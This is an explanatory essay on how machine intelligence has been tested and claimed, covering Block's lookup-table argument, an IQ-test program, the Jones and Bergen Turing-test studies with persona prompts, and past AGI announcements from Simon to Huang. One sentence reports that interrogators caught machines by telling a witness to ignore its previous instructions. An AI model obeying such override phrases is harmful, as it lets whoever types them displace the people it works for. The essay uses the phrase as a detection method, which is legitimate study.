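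Better judges would not solve the problem, according to Block, so he removed them from the definition. He considered the proposal that a system is intelligent, at least in conversation, if it can respond sensibly to anything that anyone might type. He then described a machine that meets this condition. His argument goes as follows:

1. A test has a time limit and people type at a limited speed, so only a finite number of different conversations can take place.
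2. Programmers could therefore, in principle, write down a sensible reply to everything a judge might type at every point in every conversation.
3. A machine that stored all these replies in a table and looked them up would respond sensibly to any judge.
4. This machine only matches strings of text. All the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers, and the machine itself "has the intelligence of a toaster".
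5. So the ability to respond sensibly to anything is not enough for intelligence, which also depends on how a system produces its responses.

The obvious reply is that nobody could build the table. A single message of 100 characters, using only letters and spaces, can take 27<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>143</sup>, forms, while the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. The table would still be too large without the gibberish. If judges could choose from only 1,000 remarks each time they typed, it would need 1,000<sup>30</sup>, or 10<sup>90</sup>, replies for their thirtieth message.

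McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, reports that the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot used this to defend Turing. They argued that Turing never defined thinking and claimed only that machines which do well in the game do in fact think. On their view, an impossible machine is no counterexample to a claim about the actual world. This is a good defence of the test as a practical tool, but not of the definition that Block was attacking, because a definition should also be right about machines too large to build.

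Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, attacked the fourth step instead. If researchers had a working computer model of a human mind, they could run an automatic procedure that calculated the model's reply to every possible input in advance and saved the results, much as programmers save time by storing answers they expect to need again. Nobody would have thought up any of the replies. The table would be a faster version of the original program, and McDermott argued that anyone who credits the program with intelligence should credit the table with it too. One could reasonably answer that the thinking took place while the procedure was running and that the table only records it. But this concedes that an intelligent process was needed somewhere, so Block's machine no longer shows that a trivial process would be enough. *Behaviorism and psychologism* defends behavioural definitions differently.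 It agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence, but argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows this and its inner workings do not.

The table would be too large for any machine that people can build, so a program that converses well for an hour with determined and varied judges has to work out most of its replies. But a program can fool real judges even if it is ready only for the conversations they tend to have, which is how ELIZA and A.L.I.C.E. had the success they did. Block's simpler worry about gullible judges is therefore more serious in practice.

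### A program that took IQ tests

An IQ test seems to avoid the problem of gullible judges, since the examiner only has to compare the answers with a key. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (2003) describes how a program of about 960 lines did on such tests. Pritika Sanghi, a student at Monash University in Australia, and David Dowe, who taught there, gave the program the tests and wrote the paper.

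Their program first guessed the type of question from key words. If a question contained "what", "which" or "insert" together with a word such as "number" or "series", the program treated it as a sequence to continue. It then checked whether the numbers followed one of several common patterns, such as adding or multiplying by a fixed amount, and calculated the next number. For puzzles that ask for letters to end one word and begin another, it searched a word list. For example, "re" turns "wi" and "nt" into "wire" and "rent".

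People gave the program a lot of help. They had to retype most of the questions, changing "wi..nt" to "2-wi-nt", for example. When a question couldn't be entered into the program, as with pictures, and had n possible answers, Sanghi and Dowe gave the program 1/n of a mark, the average score from guessing. They described nine groups of common questions, and the program had no method yet for seven of them, including matrices, directions and finding the odd one out.

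| Test | Program's score | Stated human average |
|---|---|---|
| A.C.E. | 108 | 100 |
| Eysenck tests 1 to 8 | 107.5, 107.5, 101, 103.25, 107.5, 95, 112.5, 110 | 90–110 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 | 80–120 |
| Testedich.de | 84 | 100 |
| A test from Norway | 60 | 100 |
| Average of all twelve | 96.27 | 92–108 |

The average of 96, which would be ordinary for a person, depends heavily on the eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, where the program averaged about 106. If those eight count as a single test, the overall average falls to about 83. The program did well on tests with a lot of mathematics and pattern recognition, and badly on those that required general knowledge or understanding language. Sanghi and Dowe had themselves suggested that a program should ideally not be specific to particular tests. If a person scored 112 on one test and 59 on another, an examiner would suspect that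 something had gone wrong with the testing.

Sanghi and Dowe wrote that people might conclude either that the program was intelligent or that IQ tests are easy to automate because giving one requires so little intelligence. The examiner reads out a fixed list of questions regardless of the answers, whereas an interrogator in Turing's game can follow up a suspicious reply. They suggested that judging the game well could be a harder test than playing it, and judging the judges harder still. They compared these three levels to writing a good academic paper, refereeing one, and choosing the referees.

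Wang explains why the same score can mean such different things. A traditional IQ is a child's mental age divided by their actual age, times 100, so a 12-year-old who performs like a typical 14-year-old has an IQ of 117. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, writes S(t) for how well a system solves problems at time t. The average speed at which it has improved since an earlier time t<sub>0</sub> is

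(S(t) − S(t<sub>0</sub>)) / (t − t<sub>0</sub>)

Children start with roughly similar abilities, so S(t<sub>0</sub>) is about the same for all of them. A child who is well ahead at 12 has therefore probably learned faster, so the score gives a fair idea of the speed of learning, which Wang considers much closer to intelligence than skill is. With computers, S(t<sub>0</sub>) can be anything. Sanghi and Dowe's program could score 96 on the day they finished it and 96 again after ten years of daily practice, which makes its speed of learning zero.

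Also in 2003, Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski proposed making tests of this kind the basis of the whole field. In *What is artificial intelligence? Psychometric AI as an answer*, they defined AI as the attempt to build systems that perform well on all established and validated tests of mental ability, including tests of creativity and mechanical skill as well as IQ tests. Under their definition, the Monash program's good results on Eysenck's tests would matter little given its scores of 59 and 60 on other tests. A list of tricks that worked on every test would be much harder to write, and the tests give researchers definite targets. But Wang's objection still applies, because psychologists validated those tests on people. A large enough set of human tests might show that a machine has many human skills, but not how it acquired them or how quickly it could acquire another.

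### Language models in the three-party game

Large language models revived conversation as a test, partly because they were clearly more than a list of tricks. *Who are you?* describes an online game in which over 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of games overall, but in only 60% of games with a language model.

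In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, then both at the University of California San Diego, ran a more controlled experiment with five-minute conversations. Participants judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and actual people 67%. Jones and Bergen described GPT-4's result as a pass because participants did no better than chance with it, but actual people were still noticeably more likely to be judged human. Each participant also had only one conversation to go on, so they had to compare the machine with their own idea of a person.

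Turing's arrangement has a person and a machine side by side. Jones and Bergen (2026) used it in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first released in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human "witness". The interrogator saw both conversations on a split screen, sent messages of up to 300 characters, and had five minutes to decide which witness was human. The final data covered 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

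Jones and Bergen gave the language models one of two written prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and included recent news and details of the experiment. The "persona" prompt added an instruction to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had chosen this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. They included ELIZA to check that interrogators were paying enough attention to spot a weak program.

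The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. Random guessing would give 50%.

| System | Students, 5 minutes | Online participants, 5 minutes | Both groups | Online participants, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 | not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26 | 47 | 38 | not tested |
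| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28 | 42 | 36 | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 | 17 |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17 | 25 | 21 | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | not tested | 59 |

The same researchers ran the 15-minute games as a later experiment, with 205 new participants and 396 games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5. Interrogators could not finish early, and each conversation had a median of 22 messages. Interrogators' accuracy did not improve with the number of messages. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people correctly told human group discussions from generated ones 61% of the time, and the length of the discussion also had no significant overall effect. Jones and Bergen left tests of an hour or more, like the one in Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor's 2002 bet, to future work.

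The result for GPT-4.5 is the strongest, because interrogators in both groups picked it as the human significantly more often than chance. LLaMa's pass with the students is weaker, because they picked it in 49 of 108 games, which is not significantly different from half. With so few games, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 55%, so the students may have been able to detect LLaMa better than chance in an experiment too small to show it.

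Whether a machine passed also depends on the threshold. Turing's forecast of 70% accuracy for interrogators requires a machine to win only 30% of games. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met that standard even with the basic prompt, and ELIZA came within three percentage points of it among the online participants. Jones and Bergen's much stricter threshold of 50% clearly separates ELIZA from the models with a persona.

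### What passing shows

The experiment gives good evidence that some language models can stand in for a stranger in a short typed conversation. ELIZA could not do this, and the interrogators could ask anything. Jones and Bergen also argue that superficial tricks cannot fully explain the result, because a machine has to seem more human than half the real people it competes with.

The results are much weaker evidence about intelligence. GPT-4o can write computer programs and explain scientific papers, while ELIZA can do little more than rephrase what people type, yet the two did about equally well. GPT-4.5's win rate doubled when Jones and Bergen changed its instructions, although its underlying abilities stayed the same. A test that measured intelligence should have scored GPT-4o far above ELIZA and given GPT-4.5 similar results both times.

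The interrogators' questions help to explain this. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about feelings, opinions, humour or experiences in half. Only 12% of games included the kind of question about knowledge or reasoning that Turing had imagined. When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the style of a witness's language. Some judged ELIZA human because they found it sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. One of the more accurate reasons interrogators gave for judging a witness human was that the witness did not know something.

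Bergen concluded in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the Turing test increasingly measures humanlikeness. But interrogators compare a witness with what they expect of people and machines, and those expectations change. They chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of games, so reversing every verdict in those games would have identified the human 73% of the time. The model was evidently different from people in some consistent way that interrogators mistook for a human quality. It played an introverted 19-year-old, while the people competing against it had no coaching. Jones and Bergen wondered whether those people would have done as well as the model if they had played the same persona.

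The need for the persona prompt also matters for claims about general intelligence, because working out how to reach an unfamiliar goal is a large part of what Goertzel, Voss and Wang each meant by the term. Jones and Bergen reasonably reply that every program needs some instructions, and that a language model without any would admit to being an AI. But the basic prompt already stated the goal. The models could act like a convincing person, but they needed researchers, who tried several prompts, to tell them what sort of person would be convincing.

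More demanding interrogators might have learned more. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Jones and Bergen could not tell whether the methods themselves helped or whether skilful interrogators happened to use them. Either way, these are methods for detecting a machine. To find out whether a witness is intelligent, an interrogator would do better to teach it something new and see whether it can use it.

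### Ng's test of unseen work

Andrew Ng proposed a test of roughly this kind, the Turing-AGI Test, at the start of 2026. He complained that businesses were announcing that AGI was near while using the term for something much easier to achieve than what most people meant by it. He defined AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.

The candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, uses a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-calling software. A judge designs several days of work that the candidate has not seen in advance. For example, the candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls while getting feedback. The machine passes if it does the job as well as a skilled human.

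Like Turing's game and unlike IQ tests, Ng's test has a judge who is free to choose what comes next. He thought this mattered because developers adjust their models, at least indirectly, to any benchmark whose questions they can see in advance. In this test, a machine would gain nothing from faking typing errors. The training period also gives the judge some evidence of learning, which neither Sanghi and Dowe's scores nor a five-minute chat provides. Ng said it would be good if every system failed, because this would calm exaggerated expectations.

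Ng's proposal leaves much to the judge. It does not specify how many jobs a machine must learn, how many judges should test it, or how much the machine may cost to run. If the machine passed one judge's test in call-centre work but failed another's in bookkeeping, his rule would not determine whether it had AGI. Companies already build systems specifically for call centres, so a machine could do well at Ng's own example with skills its makers had prepared beforehand. A judge would learn more by inventing a new job and hiring people to learn it alongside the machine.

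## What became of earlier claims that AI was solved?

Ng was complaining about businesses in 2026, but people had been announcing thinking machines since 1956. Most of the best-known early announcements were forecasts whose dates have passed, so anyone can now judge them. Claims that somebody had already built a thinking machine are harder to judge, because the people who made them seldom said what would count against them. Later writers have also changed the meaning of many of these statements by shortening them.

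### Newell and Simon's thinking machine

In January 1956 Herbert Simon told a class at the Carnegie Institute of Technology that he and Allen Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas, as his student Edward Feigenbaum later recalled. They had designed the Logic Theorist, a program that searches for proofs in formal logic. It wasn't yet running on a computer, so that winter they tested it by having people carry out its instructions.

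Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children* reports that the program later proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic, and that one of its proofs was more elegant than theirs. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw listed the program as a co-author of a short article, which the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* did not publish.

Simon made a broader claim in a 1957 lecture that he had written with Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957: When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts. "There are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create," Simon said. He then predicted that machines would improve until, "in a visible future", they could handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

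Simon warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few". Besides the Logic Theorist, he mentioned a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that designed small electric motors, one that played a fair game of checkers, and a computer in Illinois that composed music. These examples supported the claim that a machine could do something people had thought required intelligence, but each did only its own job, so they did not support the claim that one machine could do many such things.

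In the lecture, Simon also distinguished well-structured problems, which people can state exactly and solve by a known method, from ill-structured ones. His example of an ill-structured problem was drafting a sick-leave policy, where an executive is "searching for words, not numbers". He thought researchers had begun to solve such problems. But the Logic Theorist had an exact goal and an exact way to check its answers, so its problems were ill-structured only in that no practical method guaranteed a solution.

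Simon then made four forecasts for the next ten years. The clearest was that a computer would be the world chess champion unless the rules barred it. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. Simon also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, which none had done by 1967. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, but mathematicians had come up with the conjecture.

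His forecast about music was much vaguer. He predicted that critics would accept a computer's music as having "considerable aesthetic value", but didn't specify which critics or how many. A "competent judge" had already told him that the Illinois computer's music was aesthetically interesting, so he could have claimed partial success immediately.

The last forecast shows why the original wording matters. In Conversable Economist's transcription, most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs "or of qualitative statements". Almost any theory consists of qualitative statements, so this version could hardly fail. In the printed lecture, these statements had to be about the characteristics of computer programs. That prediction is far bolder, and most psychologists had not adopted such theories by 1967.

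Newell and Simon's technical work set a better standard than the lecture. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) said that a theory of problem solving should predict how well someone will do on a given task, explain which processes they use, and predict the incidental phenomena that accompany problem solving. Experimenters could check all of this by comparing a program's steps with a person's.

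### How general was the General Problem Solver?

Their next program had generality in its name. The General Problem Solver used a method that Pamela McCorduck explains in her memoir, *This Could Be Important*, in the chapter *Allen Newell*. Called means-ends analysis, it works roughly as follows:

1. Compare the present situation with the goal and identify a difference.
2. Choose an action that reduces this kind of difference.
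3. If the action isn't possible yet, make it possible by treating that as a smaller goal.
4. Repeat until no difference remains.

Someone in Leeds who wants to be in New York might choose to fly, notice that they are not at an airport, and make getting to one the smaller goal. The program was general in the sense that this method works equally well for logic and for puzzles. But people had to describe each new problem in a suitable form, including the possible actions and the differences each one reduces. By the late 1960s researchers had given it eleven kinds of task. In Voss's terms, the program had a general method but little ability to acquire a new skill without help.

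Newell kept working on the problem for the rest of his life. *The Research of Allen Newell* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) traces his work from these early programs to Soar and his search for a single theory of cognition. In a Web of Stories interview, Marvin Minsky said that another group, apparently Newell and Simon's, at first did better research than his own because they were better at getting programs to work. He thought they then levelled off because they declared too early that they had a solid theory of cognition.

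### What the newspapers said about the perceptron

In July 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, demonstrated the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to sort images. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* quotes a *New York Times* headline from 13 July, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself." The article describes the later room-sized machine as a grid of 400 light sensors.

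A *Times* report five days earlier had gone much further, saying that the US Navy, which was paying for the work, had revealed the "embryo" of a computer that it expected to be able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The list was a forecast with no date, though people sometimes quote it as a description of the perceptron. In the demonstration, an ordinary IBM computer simulated a perceptron, which after about 50 attempts learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

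The demonstration supported the claim that the machine could learn from examples, but a perceptron of this kind could not learn some simple things. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold, t. Suppose it has to output yes when exactly one of two lights is on. Either light must be enough by itself, so both weights must be greater than t. The output must be no when both lights are off, so t cannot be below zero. The sum of the two weights is therefore also greater than t, and the machine wrongly outputs yes when both lights are on.

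Minsky and Seymour Papert proved more general limits of this kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Their results did not apply to networks with several layers, which researchers learned to train effectively in the 1980s. So the perceptron could not fulfil the Navy's expectations, but the networks behind current language models still use Rosenblatt's basic idea.

### Forecasts of human-level machines

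By the mid-1960s, researchers were forecasting machines with the full range of human abilities. *Intelligence is not Artificial* quotes Simon's 1965 prediction that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". The forecast had a demanding criterion and a clear date, and by 1985 it was plainly wrong.

The same work quotes Minsky's 1967 forecast that within a generation "the problem of creating artificial intelligence will substantially be solved". This closely resembles Murray's later announcement, except that Minsky was talking about the future. "Substantially" and "a generation" are both open to interpretation, but by 2003 Minsky himself was complaining about how little the field had achieved.

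The most notorious forecast appeared in *Life* magazine on 20 November 1970. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) described Shakey (the correct spelling), a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. When told to push a block off a platform, the robot found a ramp, moved it into place, rolled up it and pushed the block off. It understood about 100 words of written English.

Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Within months it would teach itself to genius level, and a few months later its powers would be "incalculable". The list of abilities is unusually concrete, and no machine had them by 1978, when the eight years ended.

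Minsky later disputed the accuracy and context of the quotation, according to Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*. *Life*'s report does contain mistakes, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald", which is a reason for caution about its details. But Minsky was also known for extravagant remarks. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, Horgan (2026) recalls a former associate's advice from 1993 about Minsky's "outrageous utterances": "if he doesn't say it three times you shouldn't use it." Minsky may have been misquoted, or he may have said something close to the published words without meaning them as a serious forecast.

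Darrach also checked the forecast with researchers other than Minsky. Many thought it too optimistic and commonly suggested 15 years instead, but he reported that all of them expected such a machine eventually. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, later found that experts and non-experts alike most commonly predicted AI 15 to 25 years ahead. If people give the same answer in every decade, they probably aren't adjusting their forecasts much to what researchers have learned.

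### Did Deep Blue's critics move the goalposts?

When machines reached a milestone, people often decided that it had not required intelligence. Researchers call this the AI effect. Martha Pollack, who edited a leading AI journal, described it in a news report that rick++ (2003) quoted in the Usenet discussion *"father" of A.I. bashes kids*. "As soon as we solve a problem," she said, people come to see the solution as "just another computer system". Kirkham's joke about software engineering made a similar point. David Longley replied in the discussion that the behaviour had never been intelligent, whether people or machines did it.

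Chess is the best example. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, found that early researchers thought solving chess would take them to the core of intelligence. But American Heritage reports that once the excitement over Deep Blue had passed, most people saw its win as merely showing that chess could be reduced to a mass of calculations.

These people could be accused of moving the goalposts, that is, of dropping a criterion only because a machine had met it. But winning at chess may always have been a poor proxy for intelligence, and Deep Blue's win may have revealed this. One way to decide between these explanations is to look at why people chose chess before any machine had won.

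In ACM's *SIGART Newsletter Number 36* (1972), AI researchers put the best chess program at about 1,500 points on a scale where Bobby Fischer had 2,824. They blamed the gap on the lack of "abstraction, generalization, and learning", which they thought master-level chess required. The newsletter also reported the mathematician I. J. Good's forecast that once a program could beat the world champion, an "ultra-intelligent machine" superior to people in all aspects of thought would be at most five years away.

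Good's forecast could be tested because it had a condition and a deadline. Deep Blue met the condition by beating Kasparov in May 1997, but no ultra-intelligent machine existed five years later. The forecast failed because Deep Blue had reached championship level through enormous searches and chess knowledge that people had programmed, with little of the learning that researchers had expected. Winning at chess may still be good evidence of such learning in a person, who can't examine millions of positions a second.

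The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had made a similar mistake and openly corrected it. In 1979 he speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. After Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it did not. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but said a machine could play chess without thinking deeply.

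Dropping chess as a criterion was reasonable, because Hofstadter changed his mind about chess without changing his idea of intelligence, and he could point to how Deep Blue played. The charge of moving the goalposts is much fairer against someone who rejects every success without looking at how the machine achieved it, since no test result could change that person's mind. In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Minsky (1982) attributed something like this attitude to most people. He thought they would call even apparently thoughtful behaviour "a superficial imitation of human intelligence" because a computer obeys commands.

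### Minsky's complaint of 2003

By 2003 Minsky was one of the field's harshest critics. He told an audience at Boston University that AI had lost its way, and a news report followed that May. Minsky then joined the discussion that rick++ had started and posted the explanation he had given the reporter, saying the report had left out the important parts.

Minsky granted that specialised programs had succeeded at recognising printed characters, faces and spoken words, and at answering questions in particular fields. But researchers had to build an almost entirely new system for each new kind of problem, because none of the programs had common sense or could adapt to a problem it had not been programmed for. The programs also couldn't reflect on their own performance, which he thought essential for improving it.

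He then went through the alternatives:

- Cyc contained a substantial amount of common sense, but still far too little to compete with a child of two or three.
- "Baby machines" that were supposed to learn from experience had made little progress, because they started with inadequate ways of learning. "You cannot teach algebra to a cat," he wrote. This was an objection to the plans of Goertzel and Voss.
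- Neural networks and programs that evolved had solved interesting problems but never "reached high intellectual levels".
- Systems based on logic were too precise to reason by analogy.
- Robot projects mostly wasted students' time on mechanical faults and on techniques whose limits researchers had understood for decades.

Unmesh Kurup replied to Minsky by asking how much common sense a machine needs. He pointed out that a person who lacked one of Cyc's many thousands of facts would still be human, and asked whether half of them would be enough, or three quarters. Minsky had given no threshold apart from the comparison with a small child. In a later interview with Discover, Minsky put a person's common sense at perhaps 50 million small anecdotes or entries, but this was a guess and not a test of whether a machine had enough.

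Some people thought Minsky was in a poor position to complain. In July someone posted the opening of another interview with him in Aozotorp's discussion thread, where Murray was saying that AI had been solved. Bobby Bryant asked what Minsky's preferred approach had achieved in fifty years. Lawson English found it ironic that Minsky was dictating a book to speech-recognition software, which English said used variations of the technology that *Perceptrons* had tried to discredit. This was an exaggeration, because commercial dictation programs then relied mainly on other statistical methods.

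Minsky's description of the field in 2003 was fair, and it is good evidence that AI had not been solved by then. His explanation now looks weaker. Language models are neural networks, an approach he had dismissed, and a single model can answer everyday questions about cooking, travel and family arguments without anyone building a new system for each. This seems to be the most progress anyone has made on the problem he described. Someone who used to cite the lack of common sense as proof that machines were unintelligent should count this progress as evidence of intelligence, even if they think other abilities are still missing.

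### Announcements about neural networks, 2022 and 2023

In May 2022 DeepMind described Gato, a single neural network that could do 604 tasks, including playing video games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Nando de Freitas, a research director there, responded to a sceptical article by posting on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!"

News reports took this to mean that DeepMind had all but achieved AGI. But de Freitas went on to say that solving the remaining problems would deliver AGI. Models had to become bigger, safer and more efficient, with better memory and more kinds of data. When someone asked how far Gato was from passing a real Turing test, he said it was still far from doing so. He was therefore predicting that researchers could reach AGI by developing an approach they already knew. He gave no date, and his list was broad enough to cover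 most of the improvements anyone was likely to make.

The next March, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published a paper called *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the industry, quotes it in *Erdosgate* as saying it was reasonable to see GPT-4 as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. People who quote the paper's title often leave out the words in brackets. Marcus calls the paper oversold.

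Bubeck's group did state a criterion, a definition of intelligence that 52 psychologists had endorsed in 1994, which includes reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and learning from experience. They then gave GPT-4 unusual tasks, such as drawing a unicorn in a programming language meant for diagrams, to reduce the chance that it was repeating something from its training. But the group also reported that GPT-4 was poor at planning and did not learn from experience after training. Both abilities are part of the definition, so "incomplete" is an important qualification. The group admitted that their approach was informal and subjective. Outsiders could not repeat the tests exactly, because the group had used an early version of GPT-4 that the public never received.

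Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, and Peter Norvig, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, made a stronger claim that October in an essay in the magazine *Noema*, titled *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. In the text they claimed slightly less than the title, writing that current language models had achieved the most important parts of AGI. They judged the models by their breadth, since the models could discuss almost any topic, perform many tasks, work in many languages, handle images as well as text, and follow new instructions.

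The essay compares the models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was slow and unreliable but is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic one. This is a good reply to people who think that frequent mistakes rule out generality. However, computer scientists can show that ENIAC qualifies because they have a mathematical definition of a general-purpose computer, and there is no agreed equivalent for intelligence. Someone who follows Wang or Voss could accept everything the essay says about the models' breadth and still ask how well they learn.

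### Ten problems that GPT-5 "found"

In October 2025 Bubeck, by then at OpenAI, and other staff there announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to Erdős problems, famous questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems. Marcus reports that 100,000 people viewed Bubeck's post.

GPT-5 had searched the web and found proofs that mathematicians had already published, but readers took "found a solution" to mean that it had worked out a new proof. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". Bubeck deleted his post the next day and said that people had misunderstood him.

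In a longer explanation later, Bubeck said he was excited about how GPT-5 could help researchers find and connect existing results, and had not meant that AI was discovering new ones by itself. In an earlier post, on 11 October, he had written that GPT-5 solved a problem by realising that someone had solved it 20 years before. He now described that wording as tongue-in-cheek.

Finding an old proof can be difficult and valuable, especially when its author used different terms or didn't mention Erdős. But it is evidence of skill in searching and reading, whereas a new proof would be evidence of mathematical reasoning. GPT-5 could have produced a list of correct proofs either way, so checking the claim also required a thorough search for earlier publications. OpenAI's staff should have done that search before calling the problems unsolved.

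Marcus recalled OpenAI's 2019 announcement that a robot hand had "solved" a Rubik's cube. A conventional program worked out the moves, and the neural network controlled the fingers. That was impressive engineering, but many readers would have assumed that the network had solved the puzzle.

The October 2025 correction applied to one set of results and did not show that AI was incapable of solving such problems. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI tools had solved another Erdős problem, number 728, more or less by themselves, and that the result was new as far as anyone knew. This claim was better supported because mathematicians had searched for earlier solutions and computers had checked the proof.

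### Company leaders in 2026

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told *Forbes* early in 2026 that his company had basically built AGI or come very close. A few days later he said he had meant this in a spiritual sense, not literally, and that AGI would still require a number of medium-sized breakthroughs. He had given no criterion for AGI, so he could withdraw the claim without any change in OpenAI's systems. Four academics defended a literal version of the claim in *Nature* that February.

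Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, made his claim in March in response to a more specific question. The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked when an AI could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied. He noted that Fridman had not required the company to last, and imagined an AI creating a simple app that was hugely popular for a few months. But he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

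This criterion is useful because people can check whether a company exists and what it is worth. But Huang named no company that an AI had built in this way. He presented a forecast that an AI could build one as an achievement. Even a successful case might be weak evidence, because if millions of agents launched apps, one could succeed by luck. The argument resumed in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Marcus disputed that it was AGI.

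| Speaker and year | Claim | Forecast or achievement? | Stated criterion | Later judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Machines now think, learn and create | Achievement | None for "think"; a few programs as examples | True of narrow tasks; no general intelligence |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will be chess champion within ten years | Forecast | Winning the title | Deep Blue beat the champion thirty years late |
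| US Navy, as reported in 1958 | The perceptron will lead to a conscious machine that walks and talks | Forecast | A list of abilities, but no date | The perceptron had severe limits; later networks went much further |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines will be capable of any human work within twenty years | Forecast | Any work a person can do | Wrong by 1985 |
| Minsky, 1967 | AI will be substantially solved within a generation | Forecast | Vague | His own complaint of 2003 counts against it |
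| Minsky, as quoted in 1970 | Average human intelligence in three to eight years | Forecast | Five everyday abilities | Wrong by 1978; he disputed the quotation |
| Good, as reported in 1972 | Ultra-intelligence at most five years after a machine beats the chess champion | Conditional forecast | Superiority in all aspects of thought | Wrong by 2002 |
| De Freitas, 2022 | "The Game is Over" | Forecast about method | None, and no date | Scale brought large gains; his list was too broad to test |
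| Bubeck and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 is an early, incomplete AGI | Partial achievement | A psychologists' definition | GPT-4 lacked parts of that definition |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023 | AGI is already here | Achievement | Breadth of topics, tasks and languages | Disputed, mainly over the criterion |
| OpenAI staff, 2025 | GPT-5 found solutions to unsolved Erdős problems | Achievement | New solutions, as readers understood it | Withdrawn; the solutions were already published |
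| Altman, 2026 | OpenAI has basically built AGI | Achievement | None | He said he had not meant it literally |
| Huang, 2026 | "We've achieved AGI" | Forecast presented as an achievement | An AI that builds a billion-dollar company | He named no such company |

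## What happens when the criterion is fixed in advance?

Huang could announce that AI had reached general intelligence, and Marcus could deny that a newer system had, because they had never agreed on what would count. Other people have tried to agree on a criterion beforehand. Two technologists made a bet in 2002 about a Turing test. Forecasters on Metaculus predict when a machine will meet two published lists of conditions. OpenAI and Microsoft put a definition of AGI in a contract, and the ARC-AGI benchmarks test every system on the same puzzles with the same scoring rule.

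Fixing the criterion in advance makes it much harder to reinterpret a claim after the result is known. But people can still disagree about who should judge, which system took the test, and whether the test measures general intelligence.

### Kapor and Kurzweil's bet

Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). The Long Now Foundation, which encourages long-term thinking, administers the bet.

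Turing had left the length of the test and the choice of interrogators open. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) fills in both. Each trial has three judges, three human "foils" and one computer. Every judge chats by text for two hours with each of the four candidates, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation, and any candidate may invent a life story. Each judge then decides whether each candidate is a human or a machine, and ranks all four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer has to meet two conditions:

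- At least two of the three judges take it for a human.
- Its median rank is at least as high as the median rank of two or more of the foils.

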